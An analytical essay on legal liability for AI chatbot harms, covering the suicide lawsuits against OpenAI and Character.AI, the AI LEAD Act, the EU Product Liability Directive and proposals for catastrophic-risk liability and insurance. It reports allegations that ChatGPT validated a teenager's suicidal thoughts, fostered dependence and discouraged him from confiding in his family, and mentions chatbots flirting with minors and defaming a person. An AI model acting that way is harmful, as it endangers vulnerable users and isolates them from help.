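Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), GPT-4o fostered dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported a further allegation, that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted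 material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI already had the blocking tool and the precaution would have been cheap.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's argument that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, which told him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents can also use that number, since a system that detected the danger 100 times could have stopped the conversation.

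OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, quoted by Carrier Management (2025), called this an attempt to blame everyone else. The defence is weak if ChatGPT counts as a product, because designers have to plan for foreseeable misuse, as Wardlaw noted in the Snap case. It is easy to foresee that a teenager in distress will ignore the terms of service. Snap had warned users not to use its filter while driving, and that did not end the lawsuit against it.

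Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had grouped the Raines' case with 12 others. The California Superior Court (2026) did so over the Raines' objection, and paused the cases until one judge took charge of them all. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 cases by 1 December 2026, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Grouping the cases avoids repeated work, but it makes the families who sued first wait longer.

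What families must prove depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service. If it is a product, they don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Under California law, once they show that the design caused the harm, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If ChatGPT is a service, families must prove negligence in a field with few settled standards of care. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. He added that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

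OpenAI faces other cases outside this group. Judge Seeborg, who heard the investors' cases against Meta, refused to pause a wrongful death suit in favour of the state proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* quotes his reasoning that the risks a company knew about may differ between self-harm and harm to others. In Florida, a widow says ChatGPT helped the man who killed her husband in a university shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment.

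State governments have chosen an easier route. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight states brought on 14 October 2026, after one by Florida in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. To win on that charge, a state has to show that the claims were misleading, but it usually doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

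### Who wrote the chatbot's words?

A chatbot's reply seems to fall outside Section 230 because no third party wrote it. The law's drafters, Cox and Wyden, have both said they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

The opposing argument is that a language model only recombines what other people have written, in response to a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. This is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but it poorly describes a new sentence addressed to one person. Character.AI might have had a better argument than most, since its users write the descriptions that shape each character.

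OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences in Raine. In the closest ruling so far, Seeborg decided that Meta could lose that protection if its AI wrote false text for advertisers. In July 2026 Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over a chatbot that allegedly accused him of sexual assault. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

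If courts settle on this reading, developers will be liable for sentences their models compose but probably not for accurate quotations. That gives developers a reason to make chatbots quote and link to sources more, and write less in their own words, on risky subjects such as medicine.

### Lawsuits and design changes side by side

| Date | Lawsuits | Design changes | Press, regulators and legislators |
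|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces crisis-line pop-ups and stricter content limits for minors the same day | National coverage of the death |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for minors and promises parental controls | Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI describes planned safeguards the same day | National coverage; Reuters reports that Meta's rules let chatbots flirt with children |
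| September 2025 | Three more suits against Character.AI | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls | Federal Trade Commission inquiry; bereaved parents testify in the Senate |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | California enacts a chatbot law; senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | OpenAI begins using age prediction, which estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18 | California's law takes effect |

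The changes followed the lawsuits closely, often within days, but the timing alone doesn't show whether companies were reacting to the prospect of damages or to news coverage. The families' lawyers made sure that lawsuits over children's deaths drew coverage. Since any damages are years away, a company that reacts on the day of filing may be reacting to the coverage.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was the most drastic change. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, but a company in litigation has good reason not to. California's new law was probably not the direct cause, because it requires measures such as a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders to minors that they are talking to software, but does not require companies to exclude minors. The Senate bill would have required that, but senators had proposed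 it only the day before the announcement.

Meta made similar changes without facing a prominent lawsuit over a teenager's death involving its chatbots. Within about two weeks of the Reuters report, it said it would train them not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether. So press and political pressure can produce such changes without a chatbot lawsuit, though the comparison is imperfect because Meta was then about to stand trial over children's safety on its social networks.

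The lawsuits probably sped up these changes, mostly by making the deaths public and supplying documents and witnesses to reporters and legislators. There is little evidence that any company worked out its expected damages and designed its chatbot accordingly, as Meta's staff did with scam adverts.

The amount of business a company stands to lose also affects its response. Character.AI said that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18, so ending open-ended chat for them removed much of its legal risk at the loss of a small part of its business. Craigslist made a similar choice when it closed its personal adverts. OpenAI has far more young users, and schools and families rely on its product, so it kept those users and added controls.

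It is also unclear how well the controls work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, months after OpenAI launched them. In one of the newer lawsuits, his father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

### What a claim against Character.AI is worth

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing its high costs, possible litigation liabilities and pressure from regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The article also relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month, even after replacing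 its own models with cheaper open-weight ones. It would have been in serious trouble without any lawsuits, so it is a poor example of liability bankrupting an AI start-up.

Character.AI is a good example of a judgment-proof defendant. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. That is less than the company had recently been losing every four months.

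Bankruptcy stops most lawsuits against a company. Creditors with a claim on particular assets are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy, and people with injury claims share what remains with ordinary creditors such as suppliers. Suppose the sale leaves $30 million after costs, the company owes $50 million to lenders and suppliers, and injured families and states establish another $50 million in claims. If nobody has priority, each creditor gets 30 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million award receives $1.5 million. If lenders with priority hold $20 million of the debt, $10 million remains for the other $80 million of claims, and the family receives $625,000. The actual split depends on debts and claims the court has not yet settled.

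Before the bankruptcy, a further $5 million of expected damages would have cost the company's owners little, because its creditors and victims would bear most of it. Shavell describes the same problem with a person who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm. Yet Character.AI had already shut minors out of its main product, which his model would not predict from damages alone. The company needed investors or a buyer, and regulators could threaten the business itself.

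The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which can pay any judgment. Later claimants may not have such a defendant. Whether Google contributed to the settlements, and how much, is confidential. For someone harmed by a small AI company, being able to sue a wealthy backer or supplier may matter more than whether the rule is negligence or strict liability.

A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually tries to buy the business free of old claims. If the court allows that, the chatbot can continue under a new owner while the families seek damages from what is left of the old company. The sale price would then hardly reflect past harm, though it should reflect the cost of future lawsuits and regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that dozens of state attorneys general had told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. The attorneys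 general have not asked for money so far, but conditions on the sale would bind the new owner, while the families might never be able to claim damages from it.

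## AI systems as products: the AI LEAD Act and the EU Product Liability Directive

Under product liability law, a product's makers and sellers pay for harm caused by its defective design, manufacture or warnings. Families suing over chatbots first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product, which OpenAI denies in the California cases. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, would settle that question by classing AI systems as products nationwide. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers nearly all commercial software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

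### How a claimant proves a design defect

A claimant can show that a cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect by comparing it with others from the same factory. Every user of a chatbot gets much the same software, so a claimant harmed by one usually has to show that the design itself is defective. Many American courts expect her to do this by pointing to a better design. The AI LEAD Act's version of this test closely follows a 1998 summary of product law by the American Law Institute. She must prove that a reasonable alternative design, available when the developer released the product, would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

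Suppose a companion chatbot sends "I miss you" messages to users who have been away. The messages are worth $3 million a year to the company and its users together, but they do $5 million of harm, mostly to lonely teenagers. A claimant proposes switching them off for under-18s, which would cost $500,000, including age checks, and prevent $4 million of harm. A company that had not made this change would very probably be liable.

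If the company had made the change, adults would still suffer $1 million of harm a year. Preventing that would mean removing the messages completely and losing the other $2.5 million of their value. A court would probably not call that a reasonable alternative, so the adults would bear the $1 million. Lawyers call product liability strict because even a careful developer pays for a defective product, but a design that passes this test isn't defective. Liability for design is therefore close to negligence, under which customers bear the losses that reasonable precautions don't prevent.

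Nobody has figures like these in a real lawsuit, so claimants look for evidence that a rival already used the safer design, that the company used it elsewhere, or that the company's own staff proposed it. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

The alternative-design test works best on features that a company can remove without affecting the rest of the product, such as notifications. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user comes from training, and retraining it could change its answers on every other subject, so a claimant would have to show that a model nobody has trained would have been safer overall. The test therefore puts more pressure on companies to change the features around a model than to change the model's own behaviour.

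### The AI LEAD Act, clause by clause

Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill, S.2937, on 29 September 2025. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that AI companies rush products to market and leave society to pay for the harm. The bill cites the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, objected that no court had yet decided whether any company was liable for those deaths.

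The bill would give claimants four grounds for suing a developer:

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | Careless design caused the harm | The company never tested its "I miss you" messages on teenagers |
| Failure to warn | The developer carelessly left out a warning about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen | Parents did not learn that the chatbot discusses self-harm |
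| Broken promise | The product did not match a factual claim about it | The company advertised a suicide alert that did not work |
| Strict liability | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even in foreseeable misuse | A 13-year-old lies about her age and receives sexual messages |

"Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and any "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody intended the behaviour.

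A claimant need not prove an alternative design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and a defect at least partly caused it. Lanphear points out that state courts usually make the claimant rule out other reasonable causes, and that what a chatbot "ordinarily" does depends on its training, its safeguards and the user's prompt. Breaking a safety regulation would automatically make the product defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, while complying would only count in the developer's favour.

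The bill's alternative-design clause refers to the negligence ground, and the bill never defines "defective" for the strict liability ground. Claimants would probably plead strict liability and argue that they need not prove an alternative design. If courts agreed, adults harmed by the "I miss you" messages might recover the last $1 million. But courts could equally decide that "defective" means the same thing under both grounds.

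The bill covers more kinds of harm than most product law. Besides injury and property damage, it lists financial and reputational loss, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The customer whose AI agent bought the wrong filter probably has no claim against her bank, but the bill would let her sue the agent's developer.

A developer usually means the firm that trains an AI model, and a deployer the firm that uses it in a product or service, but the bill defines both more broadly. Even someone using a chatbot at home is a deployer. Deployers are normally not liable just for using a developer's system. A deployer becomes liable as if it were the developer if it intentionally misuses the system and causes harm, or deliberately changes the system's purpose or function in a way the developer neither authorised nor reasonably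 expected.

The deployer is also liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If a clinic used a chatbot from a start-up that went bankrupt, the clinic would owe patients whatever the start-up would have owed them, and its right to claim the money back would be worth little. This rule helps victims of some developers that can't pay damages, and it gives clinics a reason to check their suppliers' finances or insist on insurance. It wouldn't have helped the families suing Character.AI, because the company ran its own chatbot and there was no separate deployer to sue.

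The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from using contracts with deployers, or terms of service, to waive anyone's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm. That would probably stop companies from forcing injured users into private arbitration. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue, and the court could make the developer pay a successful claimant's legal fees. A company harmed by an AI system apparently could not sue, because the clause on who may sue mentions only individuals and public officials, although the bill's headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer".

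Claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and that period would not start until a child turned 18. A developer could therefore face a lawsuit nine years after harming a 13-year-old. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. That would compensate past victims, but it can't change designs that companies have already released.

The bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and a June 2026 entry on the tracking site BillTrack50 shows no later action. Another tracker, PolicyRisk, lists Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, as cosponsors from March 2026. The AI LEAD Act will lapse in early January unless it passes, and because Durbin is retiring, Hawley or someone else would have to reintroduce it. Lanphear thought it unlikely to pass as written and noted that opponents had blocked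 a federal product liability law in the 1980s.

### Senator Blackburn's draft and the duty of care

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), its rules on developers, deployers and contracts are much the same as those in the AI LEAD Act. The draft adds a duty of care for chatbots, and breaching it would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under federal consumer law. It would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

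A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt and without proving that a particular design is defective, but companies then have less to fear if the regulator does little. Australia's scam law has the same weakness. Blackburn's draft would leave companies no choice on age limits, because it would bar minors from AI companions and require every chatbot user to prove their age.

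Lawmakers have kept pursuing the idea, though the draft did not survive. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a House bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

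### The EU directive: easier proof, fewer kinds of loss

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software. It also covers psychological harm, lost data and property damage of any amount (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Manufacturers remain responsible for as long as they control the product, so a missing security update can be a defect.

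Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a claimant doesn't have to propose a better design. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard if all the evidence is on the developer's computers. The directive helps her with this in two ways.

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form that outsiders can understand. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, and can presume that a known defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult,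 the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the AI LEAD Act, an American family suing over the "I miss you" messages would have to show, probably with an expert witness, that switching them off for teenagers was feasible and worthwhile. Under the EU directive, a German family could ask the court to order the company to hand over its tests on teenagers. If the company refused, it would have to prove that its product was safe.

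The directive gives much less protection against financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault when the agent injures people, but not when it loses their money. The buyer of the wrong filter would get nothing under the directive. Nor would an investor ruined by a chatbot's bad advice, unless the loss led to harm such as a medically recognised illness.

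### Few countries are ready

The directive binds companies only through national laws, which the 27 member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

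Germany has since passed its law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the vote, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that parliament had approved the law that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is late, and on 4 December its government still had no bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

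If an EU country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, someone injured by an app there can't rely on the directive against the app's maker. Judges have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the injured person might be able to sue the state for missing the deadline, but neither would be quick.

The national laws will also differ. Most of the published drafts keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not. Finland and Sweden may make the presumption for technically difficult cases easier to trigger. Denmark would let courts order a company to compile new documents, and Finland would not let courts enforce disclosure orders with fines.

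Differences between EU countries that apply the directive early and those that apply it late may be too small to measure, because most AI developers release one product across the EU and will probably design it for the strictest large market. This kind of comparison was impossible under the American and British payment rules, which each took effect nationwide on a single date.

### What developers would probably build

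Neither law has produced any evidence yet, so these predictions rest on its text and on how firms have responded to other loss rules.

| Choice | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | More tests for foreseeable harm | The same, repeated after updates |
| Default settings | Safer options that rivals already offer, especially for minors | The same, plus automatic security updates |
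| Refusals and age limits | More refusals, including on money; more age checks | More refusals on health and self-harm, few on money |
| Record keeping | Written reasons for rejecting each alternative | Test records that a judge can follow |
| Losses passed to business customers | Higher fees and narrow statements of intended use | Higher fees and contracts that divide the cost of claims |

The AI LEAD Act treats testing as part of design, so skipping it would help a claimant prove negligence. But if a test reveals a risk, the developer can no longer argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Developers would therefore test thoroughly for well-known harms but have less reason to look for new ones. In most EU countries, the defence for undiscoverable defects fails if a test could have found the problem, so developers there gain less by not looking.

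Under the alternative-design test, a company that offers a safer mode as an option has proved that the mode is feasible, and a claimant will ask why it wasn't the default. Companies would therefore have a reason either to switch such modes on for everyone or not to build them. Once one large developer has made a safer setting standard, its rivals would find it harder to leave out.

Warnings are the cheapest response. They address the failure-to-warn ground, and a developer can argue that a product with clear warnings is reasonably safe without a redesign. But warnings are only a partial defence, as the Snap case showed. The AI LEAD Act also presumes that no risk is obvious to a minor, so developers would have to warn teenagers even about dangers that seem obvious. Developers will probably add many more warnings, which users will soon stop reading.

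Companies would drop some features. Suppose that, after the change for teenagers, the company earns only $800,000 a year from its "I miss you" messages, because most of their $2.5 million value is users' enjoyment. If defending lawsuits over the messages costs $1 million a year, the company will drop the messages even if it wins every case, although they are worth $1.5 million more than the harm they do. Craigslist closed its personal adverts for a similar reason. Companies would probably first drop features that are hard to defend in front of a jury, such as romantic role-play, and in many cases that would be a good thing.

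Good records help a company under both laws, but some documents can hurt it. A memo explaining that a safer design made the chatbot useless helps the defence, while one rejecting the same design because it reduced revenue helps the claimant. Meta's internal calculations about scam adverts show how damaging the second kind can be. An American company might respond by having its staff write less down, but in Europe a company with thin records would struggle to rebut a presumption. Reed Smith already advises clients to locate their design and test records, and warns that many EU countries don't keep in-house lawyers' advice confidential.

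### Why the bill may end up in the access fee

Business customers pay a fee to use a developer's model. Even if the law bans waivers, the developer can raise this fee to cover its expected liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, analyzes the consequences; the opening section introduced its main result. The paper considers one developer that supplies a model to several similar businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses add safety work of their own and compete for customers.

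Suppose the chatbot saves an agency $100,000 a year, costs the developer $20,000 to run, and causes accidents that cost $30,000. That leaves $50,000. If the agency and the developer have equal bargaining power, each gets $25,000.

| | Agency pays for accidents | Developer pays for accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Access fee | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| Agency's gain | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Developer's gain | $25,000 | $25,000 |

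Making the developer pay the $30,000 for accidents raises the fee by $30,000 and changes nothing else, including what the developer spends on safety. If it could halve the accidents by spending $10,000, the chatbot would be worth $15,000 more, but the developer would get only half of that, $7,500, in the fee negotiations, so it would refuse. If it sold to two such agencies, it would get $15,000 and go ahead. It would make the same choices whoever paid for the accidents.

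The result depends on several assumptions. When the developer is liable, Tsoy assumes that the two sides negotiate over the agency's safety work as well as the fee. If the developer can't check that work, an agency that no longer pays for accidents may do less of it, which is moral hazard. Each customer's fee also has to reflect its accidents. Developers often charge standard prices, so a cautious library would help pay for a reckless clinic's accidents, and the developer might ban clinics instead. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic harm and assumes that accidents are a small part of the business and become rarer in a predictable way with more safety training.

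The model's result changes if a law creates a new liability. Suppose travellers lose money because of a chatbot's bad advice and previously could not sue anyone. Making the developer pay raises its cost per accident, which encourages more safety work. It also makes the service less profitable, so agencies use it less and there is less to gain from making it safer. Safety spending rises if training can remove most of the new cost and falls otherwise.

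On this reasoning, the AI LEAD Act's clauses on whether the developer or the deployer pays would do little for safety as long as both are solvent and their contracts work. The clauses that let more victims sue for more kinds of harm would matter more. The EU directive's help with proof would also matter more, because somebody would have to pay for claims that used to fail.

### The industry's objections

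Lawyers who defend companies mostly worry about uncertainty. Lanphear doubts that anyone knows what "defect" means for software or how a claimant would show a distortion of behaviour. Vague terms can be expensive even for a careful developer. If a claim is worth $50,000 and defending it costs $200,000, the developer will settle whether or not its design was safe. Because it pays the same either way, it has little reason to choose the safer design.

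The sponsors reply that a national framework would make the law more predictable. The bill would end the argument over whether a chatbot is a product, which now takes up time in court. But it overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states pass stricter rules, so developers could face the federal rules and up to fifty sets of state rules. The sponsors also state that the bill does not affect expressive speech, but judges, not Congress, decide how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words.

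The other common objection is that liability will slow innovation. Barnes & Thornburg, writing about Blackburn's draft, noted a tension between its stated support for innovation and its heavy compliance and litigation burdens. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would hold companies responsible only for the results of their systems, without prescribing how to build them. That is an advantage over a fixed list of precautions like Singapore's. The committee lists an AI company, Bria AI, among the bill's supporters, but also the American Association for Justice, whose members are trial lawyers and would earn fees from the new claims.

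The study of manufacturers' research described in the section on platforms supports both sides, because it found that moderate liability encouraged research and very high liability discouraged it. Nobody knows how much liability the AI LEAD Act would impose on AI developers, and its undefined strict liability ground could greatly affect the amount.

The EU directive lets a small software supplier and the manufacturer that uses its component agree that the manufacturer will not claim compensation back from the supplier. The manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. According to Freeman and colleagues, Germany's draft leaves this provision out because the government thinks ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. The AI LEAD Act has no similar provision. A developer that persuaded a business customer to give up its right to reimbursement would probably be breaking the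 Act's ban on waivers, even if the customer were far richer than the developer.

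## Strict liability for frontier developers, and bills on harm done by AI agents

Under the AI LEAD Act and the EU directive, a victim has to prove that an AI system was defective, or persuade a court to presume it. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would drop that requirement for catastrophes caused by the most capable AI models (frontier models) and would make their developers pay, however careful they were. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published it in July as a model bill for American state legislatures to copy.

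### The model bill

The bill defines a catastrophe as 100 or more deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a company with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 deaths through separate cases of bad medical advice. The definition is therefore much broader than the bioweapon example in the Future of Life Institute's short summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

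The bill applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure each legislature could change. This threshold applies to the company, although the summary describes it as applying to the model. A developer that has crossed it once is liable for every dangerous general-purpose model it controls. The bill does not cover a company that has never crossed it, even if that company builds an equally dangerous model with less computing. As training becomes more efficient, more companies will build such models without crossing the threshold.

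The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. Its bill would solve only part of that problem. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill has no equivalent of the EU rule that lets a court order a company to disclose evidence.

If several frontier developers worked on a model, victims could collect the whole sum from any of them. For example, one company trains a model, another retrains it, and the retrained model does $5 billion of damage. If the second company has only $500 million, the first may have to pay the remaining $4.5 billion, even if the retraining was mostly to blame. Cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that only use the model would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue them under other laws.

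### Reservoirs and explosives

The legal basis is an exception to the negligence rule. In Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the House of Lords made him pay although he had not been careless. American courts developed this into the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which makes a company that blasts rock liable for the damage even if it took every precaution.

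An influential 1977 summary by the American Law Institute lists six factors for courts to weigh, including how likely and serious the harm is, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, and whether the activity is common. The model bill's findings follow the first of these closely, but replace uncommonness with the point that a few companies carry on the activity and profit from it. This avoids an argument over whether AI is now too common for strict liability. Shavell thinks it is a mistake to limit strict liability to uncommon activities.

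Judges might not reach the same result without a statute. In 1990 Richard Posner, a judge and scholar of accident law, refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because he thought care would have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore enough. An AI developer would make the same argument about any accident that a standard test could have caught. The reply is that nobody can yet guarantee how a frontier model will behave, so some accidents will probably happen despite every known precaution. The bill would settle the question by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous.

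### The defence that the AI acted on its own

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't impose strict liability. The victim still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

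AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted alone, but not the nearly identical defence that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. The model bill bars both, because it also excludes the defence that an AI model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

### A firm worth $10 billion

Strict liability works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

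A precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million to society and $5 million to the firm. If it costs $50 million, the firm won't take it, although it would save society ten times its cost. A negligence rule would do slightly better, as it did for the young payment firm in the opening section. The firm would take a $7 million precaution that counted as reasonable care, because doing so would remove its entire $10 million risk.

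The leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion. By this calculation, a firm worth $500 billion would count half of the expected harm. But much of that value comes from hoped-for profits and would largely vanish after a disaster, leaving victims much less to claim.

### Weil's proposal: charge for the warning

Some risks are too large to insure, and after the worst disasters there might be no working courts. The law professor Gabriel Weil's best-known proposal, from a 2024 paper, is to make the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. On top of compensation, the court would award punitive damages to cover the catastrophe that could have happened. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil called for three changes that would hold AI companies to account both for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

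The award is the expected uninsurable harm divided by the number of smaller accidents that the same flaw is expected to cause. Suppose the $10 billion firm's model is likely to cause one smaller accident a year that reveals the flaw, and the victims lose $10 million. The court would add $1 billion to the compensation for their losses. The firm would then have reason to spend up to $500 million on halving the risk, which is also the most that society would want it to spend.

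If there is only a 1 in 20 chance of a revealing accident, the award has to be $20 billion, which the firm again could not pay. The method therefore works only if revealing accidents are frequent. It also depends on a court estimating the 1 in 1,000 chance, and an estimate ten times too high makes the award ten times too large. A firm that could owe $1 billion over a small accident would also try hard to hide it.

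American law would have to change too. Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct by a person, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and $1 billion in punitive damages on $10 million of compensation would be 100 times. But a 1993 ruling let a jury consider the harm that might have happened, so the 2003 limit may not rule out such awards.

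### Compulsory insurance

A law could also require developers to buy insurance. If the $10 billion firm had to carry $100 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the premium would be $100 million, and the firm's own $10 billion would still be at stake.

| | Amount at stake | Expected loss | Gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
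| Firm without insurance | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| Firm with $100 billion of cover | $110 billion | $110 million | $55 million |

The firm would now buy the $50 million precaution, provided the insurer notices it and cuts the premium. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm took the precaution, the premium stays the same and the firm declines it, as before. Insurance can also give the firm less reason to be careful, because a $20 billion accident would cost an insured firm nothing but wipe out an uninsured one.

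Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Insurers can inspect, set conditions, leave part of each loss with the customer, refuse cover, and pay for safety research. But they have sometimes underpriced risks to win business and encouraged box-ticking. Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophes that harm people who aren't the firm's customers, because customers already put some pressure on a firm to be safe.

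Trout therefore rejects a broad insurance requirement that covers every kind of AI accident thinly. He wants a mandate for catastrophes only, which would push the few major developers into a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He concludes that this kind of insurer is unlikely to emerge without government intervention. The mandate would also ban insurers owned by a single developer, since those only move the firm's own money around. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which could gain from such a mandate.

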